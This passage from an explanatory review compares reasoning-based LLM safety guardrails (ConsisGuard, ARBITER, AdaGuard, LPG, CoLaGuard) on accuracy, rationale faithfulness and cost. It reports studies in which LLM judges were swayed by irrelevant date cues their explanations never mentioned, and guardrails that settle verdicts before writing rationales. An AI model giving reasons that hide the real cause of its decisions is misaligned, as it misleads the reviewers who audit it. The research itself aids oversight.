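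L_sft = −log P(R, Y* | C, X)

where Y* is the correct label. The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's rationale followed by the correct verdict.

When a teacher model is given the label, its rationale will rarely support a different one, even when that label is wrong. Suppose a dataset wrongly marks the question about the missed tablet as harmful. A capable teacher could write that double doses endanger health, cite the constitution's "physical health" category and conclude "harmful". The verdict would follow from the rationale, so only the grounding score could reveal the mistake.

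*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* raises the related objection that a guardrail trained on such rationales learns to support a decision already made, and gets no practice in weighing a harmless reading of a message against a harmful one. The objection applies equally to GuardReasoner, since Liu and colleagues also gave their teacher the labels. ConsisGuard's teacher may not have received the label, because the printed prompt has a place for the risk categories but none for it.

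### Aligning the parts that reason and the parts that decide

A student model that imitates consistent rationales may learn to write them without basing its verdicts on them. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, Functional Coupling Alignment, which works on the model's internal activity.

A language model has many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, which intervenes on individual components and measures the effect on the output. This identifies one set of heads that matters for writing the rationale and another that matters for the verdict. Adding up the average activity of each set gives two vectors, v_R for reasoning and v_Y for deciding. The same calculation on highly consistent examples gives two fixed targets, v_R* and v_Y*. The alignment loss is

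L_fc = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first term pulls the reasoning vector towards its target, and the second does the same for the deciding vector. The third, weighted by η, keeps the difference between the two vectors close to their difference in the consistent examples.

The third term makes the loss larger when the two vectors drift apart than when they drift together. If each vector were a single number and both overshot their targets by 1, the first two terms would add up to 2 and the third would be zero. If v_R overshot by 1 and v_Y undershot by 1, the first two terms would still add up to 2, but the third would be 4η.

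The full loss of the second stage is

L = L_sft + α × L_fc + γ × L_ref

The first term keeps the student learning from the teacher's rationales. The second is the alignment loss, weighted by α. The third, L_ref, penalizes movement of the student's output probabilities away from those of a frozen copy saved after the first stage. This limits how much the alignment can disturb what the student has already learned.

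Since the vectors are averages, this loss can't check individual messages. A guardrail could match both targets and still contradict itself on the question about sleeping pills.

### A small lead that depends on the base model

Wang and colleagues tested ConsisGuard on five benchmarks of prompts and five of responses. These are the average F1 scores, weighted by the size of each benchmark:

| Guardrail | Prompts | Responses |
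|---|---|---|
| ConsisGuard-7B | 81.58 | 81.65 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | 81.22 |
| ConsisGuard-3B | 80.96 | 81.11 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 80.47 | 80.80 |
| WildGuard-7B (no rationale) | 77.68 | 78.02 |

ConsisGuard-7B leads GuardReasoner-8B by 0.76 points on prompts and 0.43 on responses. It leads on nine of the ten benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but most of the leads are small. The largest, almost four points, is on HarmBench's 239 prompts.

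Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. For a comparable guardrail with eight billion parameters, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 F1 points across three runs on individual benchmarks. An average over five benchmarks should vary less, but a half-point lead is still hard to interpret from one run.

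The base models also differ. GuardReasoner started from Meta's Llama models, and the main versions of ConsisGuard from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Llama models, so a closer comparison is possible (prompts first, responses second):

| Base model | GuardReasoner | ConsisGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 80.47 / 80.80 | 80.35 / 80.79 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.82 / 81.22 | 80.59 / 80.86 |

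When the base models are of the same family and size, ConsisGuard is slightly behind in all four comparisons. The differences are too small to show that its method is worse, but its lead in the main results probably comes from Qwen2.5 rather than from better reasoning about policy.

Even then, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two guardrails had different teachers and GuardReasoner had an extra round of training on difficult messages. Still, GuardReasoner has no constitution and does about as well as a guardrail whose teacher reasoned from one.

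### More consistent verdicts aren't always more accurate

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about the parts of their own method, because they removed or replaced them one at a time. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Version | F1, prompts | F1, responses | S_pec, prompts | S_pec, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without distillation | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
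| Without the second stage | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| DPO in place of the second stage | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

The distillation stage accounts for most of the improvement in F1. Removing it lowers F1 by 5.68 points on prompts and 3.80 on responses, whereas removing the second stage lowers it by only 0.48 and 0.87. On prompts, most of the gain from distillation comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, where F1 rises by about eight points each, compared with 1.4 on WildGuard's test set.

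The consistency scores rank the versions differently from F1. The version without distillation is at least as consistent as the version without the second stage, even though its F1 is about five points lower on prompts and three on responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely, gives the highest consistency in the table, but its F1 is below the full model's on both tasks. Compared with no second stage, DPO's F1 is 0.10 points higher on responses and 0.41 lower on prompts.

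These results weaken the claim that consistency improves accuracy. When training raises consistency directly, as with DPO, accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues supported the claim by sorting messages by S_pec and finding lower F1 in the less consistent groups. But a difficult message can cause both a confused rationale and a wrong verdict, so that pattern would appear even if neither caused the other.

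The second stage seems to need the particular heads that causal tracing finds. Aligning the same number of random heads gave a lower F1, and so did aligning the model's last layer. ConsisGuard also outperformed ordinary training on the same amount of synthetic data, so extra data can't explain the whole gain. But there is no run without the third term of L_fc, which preserves the relation between reasoning and deciding, so the benefit could come from the first two terms alone.

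Wang and colleagues also report that the second stage brings the internal vectors closer to those in consistent examples, which is expected because L_fc trains the model to do this.

### How much the consistency score can tell

The untrained base model already scores above 8 out of 10 for consistency, although its F1 is below 70. General-purpose LLMs evidently give verdicts that mostly match their own reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. The high baseline leaves little room for improvement, and small differences near the top of the scale are hard to interpret. If λ were 0.5, and every contradictory output scored 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, an average of 9.39 could mean either that 15% of verdicts contradict their rationales or that none do and all the scores are slightly below 10.

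The judge's scores are also noisy. The same base model, with identical F1 scores, gets 8.02 for prompts in one published table and 8.39 in another. This 0.37-point difference is larger than the 0.28 points the second stage adds.

Wang and colleagues don't name the judge model. They print a prompt for the entailment score but none for grounding, and the entailment prompt doesn't include the constitution. It also covers more than entailment. The judge must subtract two points for each type of harm the rationale misses and penalise rationales that misread context, but a verdict can still follow from a rationale with these faults.

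The prompt also sets a higher standard for harmless verdicts. The rationale for a harmful verdict needs at least one explicit chain of evidence, but the rationale for a harmless verdict must rule out every possible harm. A guardrail that allows the question about the missed tablet because the permitted list covers it could therefore lose points for not discussing privacy or fraud.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues use the same kind of score to select the training data and to measure the result. A student trained on rationales that the judge scores highly will tend to write rationales that also score highly, whether or not a human reviewer would find them better. They acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases and that more human validation would help. Their case would be stronger if people had scored even a few hundred rationales.

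Most importantly, the judge reads only the text. If a guardrail settled on "unsafe" as soon as it read a message and then wrote a rationale to fit, the judge could still give it 10 for entailment. Na finds signs of this in another reasoning-based guardrail, whose verdict seems fixed before the reasoning begins. To test whether a rationale affects the verdict, a researcher has to change the rationale and check whether the verdict changes too. For example, they could keep the message the same, replace "violation (a) covers this" with "the permitted list covers this", and have the guardrail complete the verdict. Wang and colleagues intervene on attention heads to choose where to align the model, but they don't report such a test on the finished guardrail.

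### No run removes the constitution

The path C → R → Y begins with the constitution, but none of the published experiments removes or edits it. The closest is Wang and colleagues' test of the data filter. When they selected rationales without the grounding score, F1 fell by 1.68 points on prompts and 1.56 on responses. Without the entailment score, it fell by 0.70 and 0.67. Choosing rationales that apply the policy well therefore seems to matter more than choosing rationales that match their verdicts. But the constitution stayed the same, so a rationale may have received a high grounding score simply because it was a sensible analysis of harm.

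It is also unclear whether the finished guardrail receives the constitution, because the printed inference prompt leaves out the risk categories. If that prompt is complete, the guardrail learned the constitution only through the teacher model's rationales. To add an exception for novelists, a developer would then have to generate new rationales and retrain the guardrail.

Two experiments would help settle the matter. One is to train two students on the same messages with the same teacher, but give the teacher the constitution for only one student. The other is to put the constitution in the finished guardrail's prompt, delete a clause and check whether the affected verdicts change, as researchers have done with DynaGuard.

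### What people found when they read the rationales

Human readers have checked the reasoning of ARBITER, the guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. ARBITER writes a short case for reading a prompt as safe, then one for reading it as unsafe. It compares the two, states which is stronger, and outputs a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the phrases that make the prompt unsafe. ARBITER has general definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" but no detailed constitution, so the human check tests whether the verdict follows from the reasoning (entailment), not whether the reasoning is based on a constitution's text (grounding).

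Two annotators read ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. The written deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases, and the annotators agreed with each other 97.5% of the time. ARBITER's one-word winner matched its final label in 99.5% of cases, so almost all the mismatches arise between the written deliberation and the one-word winner.

Those mismatches may well make ARBITER more accurate. The deliberation favoured the correct label for about 80% of the prompts. The guardrail's error rates on the full test set suggest that its final label would be correct for about 86% of a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. If that estimate holds here, most mismatches in which the deliberation favoured a label were cases where the final label was correct and the deliberation was wrong, so forcing the label to match the deliberation would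 have lowered accuracy. Some of the mismatches may also be deliberations that never reached a conclusion, because ARBITER has only 40 tokens to write them.

ARBITER's training may explain this. Its base model writes the training deliberations without knowing the correct label, so some of them argue for the wrong side. The student then learns to give the correct label after them anyway. An extra loss term pushes the model's internal representations of the deliberation to resemble those of the correct case, but it doesn't change the text.

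A mismatch is still a problem for a reviewer. If a user appeals a blocked message, the pharmacy can't justify the block with a deliberation that calls the message harmless. Reviewers also can't assume that the other 85% are sound, since a deliberation and a label can agree and both be wrong. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of how to train guardrails that reason, warns that the guardrails' reasoning may contain errors.

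### Whether the cited evidence matters

ARBITER's list of phrases allows a more direct test. The developers took prompts that ARBITER had correctly labeled unsafe, deleted the phrases it had cited, and ran it again on the edited prompts. If the verdict depended on those phrases, the probability of "unsafe" should fall.

Deleting the evidence ARBITER had cited lowered its average probability of "unsafe" by amounts that varied with the dataset. When ARBITER was trained and tested on the Aegis 2.0 data, the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54 after one deletion and to 0.19 after all of them. When it was trained and tested on WildGuard's data, the probability fell only to 0.88 and then to 0.56, so on average it still leaned towards "unsafe" without any of the evidence it had cited.

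This is good evidence that ARBITER's verdicts depend at least partly on the phrases it cites. A control that deletes other phrases of the same length would make the evidence stronger, since removing any part of a short prompt can make it less alarming. The test also doesn't involve the deliberation. ARBITER lists the phrases after the label, so they could accurately describe the evidence even if the deliberation had no effect on the verdict.

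Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, asked whether guardrails' explanations point to the right part of a text. Three LLMs labeled prompts, responses and the assistant's own reasoning, and copied out the passages that supported each label. Wu and colleagues then measured how many words a guardrail's evidence had in common with those passages, using an F1 score for individual tokens. These are the results for prompts:

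| Guardrail | Verdict F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27 | 11.68 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.96 | 10.74 |
| Octopus-14B | 82.59 | 9.53 |

Evidence F1 stays below 15% for both responses and the assistant's reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that guardrails struggle to extract the evidence for their judgments.

But the scores probably make the guardrails look worse than they are. Wu and colleagues say the test examines the guardrails' explanations. If a whole explanation counts as the evidence, its length alone will lower the score. Suppose the right passage has eight tokens and a guardrail quotes all of them in an 80-token explanation. Its evidence F1 is 2 × 8 / (8 + 80), or 18%, even though it found the right passage. An explanation that paraphrased the passage correctly would score even lower. The test therefore shows that the explanations don't resemble short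 quotations, which is much less worrying than if they cited the wrong evidence.

*TRACE* also measured how well guardrails name the category of harm in a prompt, which bears more directly on policy grounding. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did best, with an F1 of 62.25, but this was almost 25 points below its F1 for verdicts. PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 for verdicts (91.17) but only 16.63 for categories. Guardrails trained on other lists of categories are at a disadvantage here, so part of the gap may come from differences in category names. Even so, a correct verdict is weak evidence that a guardrail has identified the right kind of harm.

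### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers have tested the faithfulness of explanations more thoroughly in LLM judges, which compare two answers and choose the better one, than in guardrails. A guardrail does a similar job when it compares a message with a policy. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) defines a faithful judge in practical terms, as one whose decision and explanation stay the same when only an irrelevant cue changes, such as a label naming the author.

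Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied this kind of test to six models. In one version, they labeled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found the same pattern, with models citing clarity, fluency or completeness whichever answer they chose.

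Some judges mentioned the dates in their explanations but were still influenced by them. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but their choices shifted by 32 and 37 points.

Three things limit how far this result applies to guardrails. The models are older, and each condition had only 100 pairs of answers. Choosing between two good answers is also more subjective than checking a message against a clause, so irrelevant cues may affect the choice more. Finally, Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice and then a short reason. If the models answered in that order, the reason came too late to affect the choice, whereas a reasoning-based guardrail writes its rationale first. A developer could run the same test on a guardrail by attaching an irrelevant date to each message and checking whether verdicts change without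 the rationales mentioning the date.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether LLM judges reach the right decision for the reasons human experts give. They split the experts' explanations into separate points, asked 19 LLMs to list their own reasons, and had another LLM match the two lists one to one. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

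One example concerns advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second set of advertisements, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 found both faults. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second set, but its reasons matched none of the experts'. It praised the set for using emojis and for *stating* that it was under 100 characters. Across the test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the human reasons.

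Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained models with GRPO in two ways. One version received a reward only for the correct choice. The other received

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise, and R_rationale is higher when the model lists more of the human reasons and puts them first. These are the shares of human reasons that the models recovered:

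| Training | General tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the choice only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the choice and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the choice of answer made the written reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the reasons were written to fit a choice already made. The same problem could arise in guardrails such as GSPR, whose reward ignores the quality of the rationale.

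Decisions also improved along with the reasons. Averaged over two benchmarks, the combined reward raised accuracy from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. That is a much clearer benefit than Wang and colleagues found when they raised ConsisGuard's consistency with DPO. Human reasons probably help more because they give the model new information about what to look for, such as the character limit, while a reward for internal consistency only requires the model's verdict to match its reasoning.

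Multiplying also avoids the weakness of ConsisGuard's average. The model earns nothing if its choice is wrong, however good its reasons, or if it gives none of the right reasons. Both parts seem necessary. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model started to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning, which is the deliberation-to-enforcement gap in another setting.

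To apply this method to a guardrail, a developer would need people to record why each message is or isn't a violation, ideally citing the clause that decides it. For the missed tablet, the note could be as short as "permitted list, missed doses". Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that such notes add little work if annotators already explain their labels, but most moderation datasets contain only the labels. Having an LLM write the notes would be cheaper, but it would bring back the problem with ConsisGuard's teacher, which can write a convincing reason for a wrong label.

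## Does writing out the reasoning improve the verdict enough to justify its cost?

A guardrail that writes a rationale takes roughly three to forty times as long to reach each verdict, so the rationale has to improve the verdict or be useful to someone who reads it. In controlled comparisons, rationales add at most about one F1 point on the kinds of harm a guardrail was trained on. On unfamiliar policies, they add between zero and about six points, and most of that gain seems to come from a minority of hard cases.

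### The case for reasoning

*Safety Through Reasoning*, a paper from NVIDIA, describes several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained differently on WildGuard's training data. One version gave the label directly, and another wrote a rationale first. DeepSeek-R1 generated the rationales from the risk taxonomy, the exchange and the correct label. The researchers read 100 of them, found repetition, overthinking and explicit mentions of the label, and built filters to remove these faults.

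They also trained a version on one-sentence rationales and a dual-mode version, which learned to write rationales on half of its examples and bare labels on the other half. A marker in the prompt selects the mode. These are the F1 scores:

| Version | Standard safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Full rationale | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
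| One-sentence rationale | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Dual mode, rationale on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Dual mode, rationale off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |

The last two columns show results on custom policies. DynaGuardrail (a different dataset from DynaBench) includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien covers settings where the usual assumptions about harm don't hold, such as games that allow slurs or film work that needs graphic descriptions.

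Full rationales add 0.9 points on the standard benchmarks and 0.5 on DynaGuardrail, but 6.4 on CoSApien. Training on labels alone did not raise the CoSApien score above the untrained Llama model's 82.2. The label-only guardrail may have learned WildGuard's boundary and kept applying it even where the policy set a different one. CoSApien scores are fairly noisy, but the standard deviation of 2.0 points across four runs of the reasoning guardrail is well below the 6.4-point gain.

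*Safety Through Reasoning* also reports that, with its rationale switched off, the dual-mode guardrail is as fast as the label-only one and scores 1.5 points higher on the standard benchmarks. So training on rationales seems to help even when the guardrail doesn't write one. On CoSApien, however, the dual-mode guardrail scores 3.3 points lower with the rationale off than with it on.

These scores come from one training run per version, so the small differences could be luck. However, the same trends appeared when the researchers repeated the main experiments with the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

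### The same model without rationales

Na makes the opposite case with a similar experiment. Using GuardReasoner's training data, he trained each base model once on the rationales and labels and once on the labels alone. The data, the optimizer and the training schedule stayed the same. His main score averages the F1 for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, over three training runs:

| Base model | Parameters | With rationale | Labels only |
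|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The rationale makes no measurable difference to the Llama model's score. It lowers T5's score by seven points, but Na gives this result less weight because models of that type can make errors when they generate text from their own earlier output. LeanGuard, the guardrail built on ModernBERT, scores highest. ModernBERT can't write a rationale because it is an encoder, which processes the whole text at once and outputs scores for fixed labels.

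LeanGuard also beats the published GuardReasoner models with one and three billion parameters, which score 82.05 and 82.50. Those models also differ from LeanGuard in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale. Na acknowledges this and claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. He still concludes that a rationale doesn't help "on a fixed base, at both 1.24B and 3B", but he didn't train a label-only version of the 3B model, so the controlled comparison covers only the smaller size.

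NVIDIA found that writing out the reasoning gained 0.9 points on standard benchmarks with an eight-billion-parameter model, while Na's LeanGuard study found no gain with a model about one sixth that size. These results are compatible, since a small model may write rationales that are too poor to help.

### Is the verdict settled before the rationale?

Na argues that a rationale can't add information, because the guardrail generates it from the message alone. A rationale could still make the decision easier to compute, as written steps do in long division. He ran two tests to find out whether it does.

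The first uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Na trained the probe on the guardrail's state just before the verdict, then applied it to states from early and midway through the rationale. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guardrail settles the verdict before it writes the rationale.

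This is suggestive, but the guardrail has read the entire message before it writes its first word, so some signal of harm should already be present. If 0.67 is an average over many messages, it could also stay flat while confidence rose for some messages and fell for others.

In the second test, Na had the guardrail write several new rationales for each message and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original verdict on 5.08% of inputs.

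The low figure shows that verdicts are stable, but the rationales could still be improving them. If ten people work out 17 × 24 on paper, they may use different steps and almost all get 408, but most of them would do worse without the steps. A more direct test would compare each verdict with the one the guardrail gives without a rationale. Na's comparison of the two Llama versions does this for overall accuracy, and is the stronger evidence for his view.

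Both tests use a fixed boundary. GuardReasoner's data contain no policies, so the guardrail never has to interpret an unfamiliar rule. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps, rules that combine, and decisions that require looking something up. The pharmacy's rewritten clause, which includes an exception and a line on precedence, is closer to this description than anything in Na's data.

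Na also points out that an encoder takes few resources to retrain when a policy changes. LeanGuard still reaches 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, or about 32,000 labelled examples. But a developer who has just added a clause has no labelled examples for it.

### Reasoning only about the hard policies

Capital One, an American bank, published a guardrail in October 2026 that decides for itself when to reason. *AdaGuard* describes it. (The guardrail for agents that learned through SafePO has the same name but is a separate project.) It takes a user's message and a list of policies, and gives a verdict for each policy. It has three modes:

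- With reasoning off, it outputs only the verdicts.
- With reasoning on, it analyses the message, then explains each policy and how the message relates to it.
- In automatic mode, it analyses the message, labels each policy as easy or hard to apply, and explains only the hard ones.

The researchers labeled the training data by having three LLMs judge each pair of message and policy 32 times. They counted a pair as hard if any of the three LLMs gave its own most common answer in fewer than 85% of its attempts.

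Supervised training taught the guardrail the output format, but in automatic mode it then almost never reasoned. Reinforcement learning corrected this. Whenever the guardrail chose to reason about a policy, the researchers generated a second verdict without a rationale and scored the first one by comparing the two:

| Verdict with rationale | Verdict without | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
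| Right | Right | +1.0 if the policy is hard, +0.8 if it is easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A correct verdict without reasoning earned +1.0, so reasoning about an easy policy lowered the guardrail's score by 0.2. An LLM also rated the quality of each rationale, which could raise or lower some of these scores. When the researchers left out the comparison, the guardrail soon reasoned about nearly every policy.

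Comparing the second verdict with the first also directly tests the effect of reasoning, which Na's resampling does not. Near the end of training, the version built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B changed a wrong verdict to a right one on about 23% of the policies it reasoned about, and a right verdict to a wrong one on about 17%. For the version built on NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 4B, the figures were 20% and 18%.

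The verdict therefore differs when the guardrail writes a rationale far more often than Na's 5% would suggest. But the guardrail marked these cases as hard, so two answers may differ by chance. Chance alone would produce as many corrections as mistakes, so the useful figure is corrections minus mistakes, about six percentage points for Gemma and two for Nemotron.

These are the results for the finished Gemma version, with DynaGuard for comparison. The first two columns give F1, and the others give averages per message:

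| Guardrail and mode | Five standard benchmarks | New policies | Seconds | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 89.8 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 90.0 | 88.2 | 11.6 | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.5 | 669 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no rationale | 84.0 | 79.6 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard-8B, rationale | 84.8 | 79.4 | 6.7 | 151 |

Reasoning about everything adds 1.6 points on new policies and takes about nine seconds longer. Automatic mode adds the same 1.6 points but takes only about five seconds longer. It can't save more time because it still analyses every message, even when all the policies turn out to be easy. DynaGuard's rationale doesn't improve its results on new policies, so the ability to write one is evidently not enough to improve the verdict.

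The average hides that reasoning helps mostly on hard policies. F1 barely changes with the mode on easy policies, but forcing the Gemma model to reason raised its F1 on hard ones by seven to nine points, both before and after supervised training. The fully trained Nemotron version gained 23 points on hard policies. Even so, AdaGuard's F1 in automatic mode is only 63.5 on hard policies, compared with 90.0 on easy ones.

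The "new policies" differ from those in the training data more in wording than in subject. The test covers 15 categories, including hate speech, self-harm, fraud and drugs, and the training data come from safety datasets that cover much of the same material. A developer's ban on unauthorized refunds would be a harder test, and reasoning might well matter more there.

The labels may also favour reasoning. Another Gemma model, larger than AdaGuard, wrote the reference verdicts after writing its own rationales. On hard policies, a "correct" answer therefore means one that agrees with a model that reasoned first. The researchers had one person check 82 of the generated rationales, and that person agreed with the automatic evaluator in 93% of cases on whether the verdict was right. But one annotator and 82 examples are too few to establish how reliable the hardest labels are.

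### More reasoning can make verdicts worse

*AdaGuard* also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Five standard benchmarks | New policies | Seconds | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.1 | 199 |
| Medium | 90.6 | 86.6 | 22.1 | 570 |
| High | 82.8 | 77.7 | 63.0 | 1,600 |

Medium effort takes almost three times as long as low effort and improves neither average. High effort takes about a minute per message and scores nine points lower on new policies. Its score also falls on all five standard benchmarks.

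The researchers discuss this model's overall score but don't explain the drop. Long rationales may have hit a limit on output length, so that some answers ended before the verdict and counted as errors. Alternatively, the model may have thought for too long and changed a correct first judgment. Counting the answers with no verdict would help distinguish these explanations. If the length limit caused the drop, we can learn little from the result about reasoning, but a lot about how to configure the software.

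Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that the highest setting is the safest. *Safety Through Reasoning* supports a milder version of this warning, since rationales of about 15 tokens did as well on its standard benchmarks as those of about 300.

### How much a rationale costs

Published estimates of the cost differ widely because they measure different things. *Safety Through Reasoning* reports 0.019 seconds per message for a guardrail without rationales, 34.9% more for one-sentence rationales and 170.7% more, or about 0.05 seconds in total, for full ones. Writing 300 tokens in that time would require about 6,000 tokens a second, far faster than a model of this size writes a single answer on the eight graphics processors the researchers used. They processed many messages at once, so the figure is almost certainly the total time divided by the number of messages. It reflects the developer's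 computing bill, which roughly triples with full rationales.

The slowdown from reasoning is much larger for a single message, which is what a user waits for. Li and colleagues ran GuardSet-X messages one at a time, and Qwen3-4B took 0.25 seconds without thinking and 9.7 seconds with it. If the product holds back the assistant's answer until the verdict arrives, thinking makes the user wait more than nine seconds longer for every reply.

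Na estimates that a reasoning guardrail needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. He multiplies the computation for one pass over the input by the length of the rationale, about 100 tokens, and by the ratio of the models' sizes. This estimate is too high, because LLM software normally stores its work on earlier tokens and processes only the newest one. With a 500-token message, a 100-token rationale adds about a fifth to the computation. Including the difference in model size, the reasoning guardrail needs roughly four times as much as LeanGuard. The rationale still causes a delay, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another. Na gives the example of a robot whose guardrail must answer within one step of its control loop, which leaves no time for a rationale.

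Rationales may also make a guardrail harder to tune. Once a guardrail has written in its rationale that a message is harmful, it gives the word "harmful" a probability close to 1, whether the case was obvious or borderline. A developer who wants fewer false alarms then has little basis for deciding which flags to drop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages, while Na's reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%.

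This comparison involves two different architectures, so the rationale may not explain the whole gap. Na also took the reasoning guardrail's score from a single token. Generating several rationales for each message and scoring it by the share that end in "harmful" might rank messages better, but it would multiply the compute again.

### Reasoning without words

Two projects from May 2026 try to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. Normally an LLM picks a word, converts it into a list of numbers and takes those numbers as its next input. In latent reasoning, the model skips the word and feeds its internal state back in. It does this a fixed number of times and then writes the verdict.

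Li and colleagues, whose clause-deletion probe found that DynaGuard often does not use the rule it should be enforcing, built LPG to reason in latent steps instead of text. A teacher model first learns to write an analysis in two stages, identifying the user's intent and then the relevant policies. LPG replaces the first stage with four latent steps and the second with six, but it still gives its verdict as text, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

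Li and colleagues use several training signals to make the latent steps carry useful content. The most important pulls LPG's internal state at the start of the verdict towards the teacher's state at the same point. Without it, accuracy on GuardSet-X falls by almost 20 points. Another trains the model to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from the latent steps.

LPG averages 84.5% accuracy and 77.9 F1 on GuardSet-X and the harder version of DynaBench, compared with 76.7% and 68.2 for DynaGuard-8B. Almost all of the lead comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG was trained on that benchmark's training data while DynaGuard was not. On PolicyGuardBench, which neither guardrail trained on, LPG beats DynaGuard-4B by less than a point of F1, 77.9 to 77.0. LPG takes 0.75 seconds per message, which is about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with thinking but slower than DynaGuard-4B, which takes 0.23 seconds.

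A more informative comparison is among versions of LPG on the harder DynaBench:

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.1% | – |
| Ten latent steps | 72.2% | 0.9 |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4.2 |

This is the nearest published equivalent of Na's experiment with rules in the input. Written reasoning adds five percentage points and latent reasoning adds four. The test set is small, so five points is about 27 messages, and a guardrail that never flags anything would score about 66%. Still, the result fits Na's prediction that reasoning helps when a guardrail has to find and apply the relevant rule.

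CoLaGuard, the guardrail in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, learns in stages to reason without writing the reasoning out. It first learns to write GuardReasoner's rationales in full. Training then replaces the first step of each rationale with one latent step, then the first two with two, and so on up to six. A last stage deletes any rationale text that is left. Each latent step mixes the model's internal state with the numerical form of the words it would most likely have written next. Without this mixing, F1 fell by two points.

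These are the results for the versions with eight billion parameters:

| Guardrail | Average F1 | Milliseconds | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 83.77 | 4,408 | 289 |
| CoLaGuard | 83.78 | 342 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.55 | 111 | 4 |

CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner in about one thirteenth of the time, but it wasn't compared with a model trained on the same data with labels only. Na trained several such models and found that adding rationales didn't help, so CoLaGuard's score may come from its training data rather than from latent reasoning. The CoLaGuard researchers report that F1 falls to 80.92 when they remove all six latent steps from the finished guardrail. But the guardrail was trained with those steps, and it might have scored higher if it had been trained without them.

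CoLaGuard also has no constitution. Its speed shows that a developer can compress reasoning about familiar harms, but LPG is so far the better evidence that compression also works for reading rules.

### What an auditor loses

Suppose the pharmacy's guardrail misreads violation (b) and blocks the patient who missed a tablet. With a written rationale, the developer can see the misreading and add a definition of "getting high". LPG would output only "unsafe" and the clause number, which shows the developer which text to review but not how the guardrail misread it. CoLaGuard would output only "unsafe". The developer would have to guess at the problem, edit the constitution and test many similar messages.

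*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* warns that a guardrail may inherit biases from the rationales it learned from, and that these biases may be harder to detect when the reasoning is latent rather than written out. A reviewer could notice if a written rationale treated every mention of opioids as suspicious.

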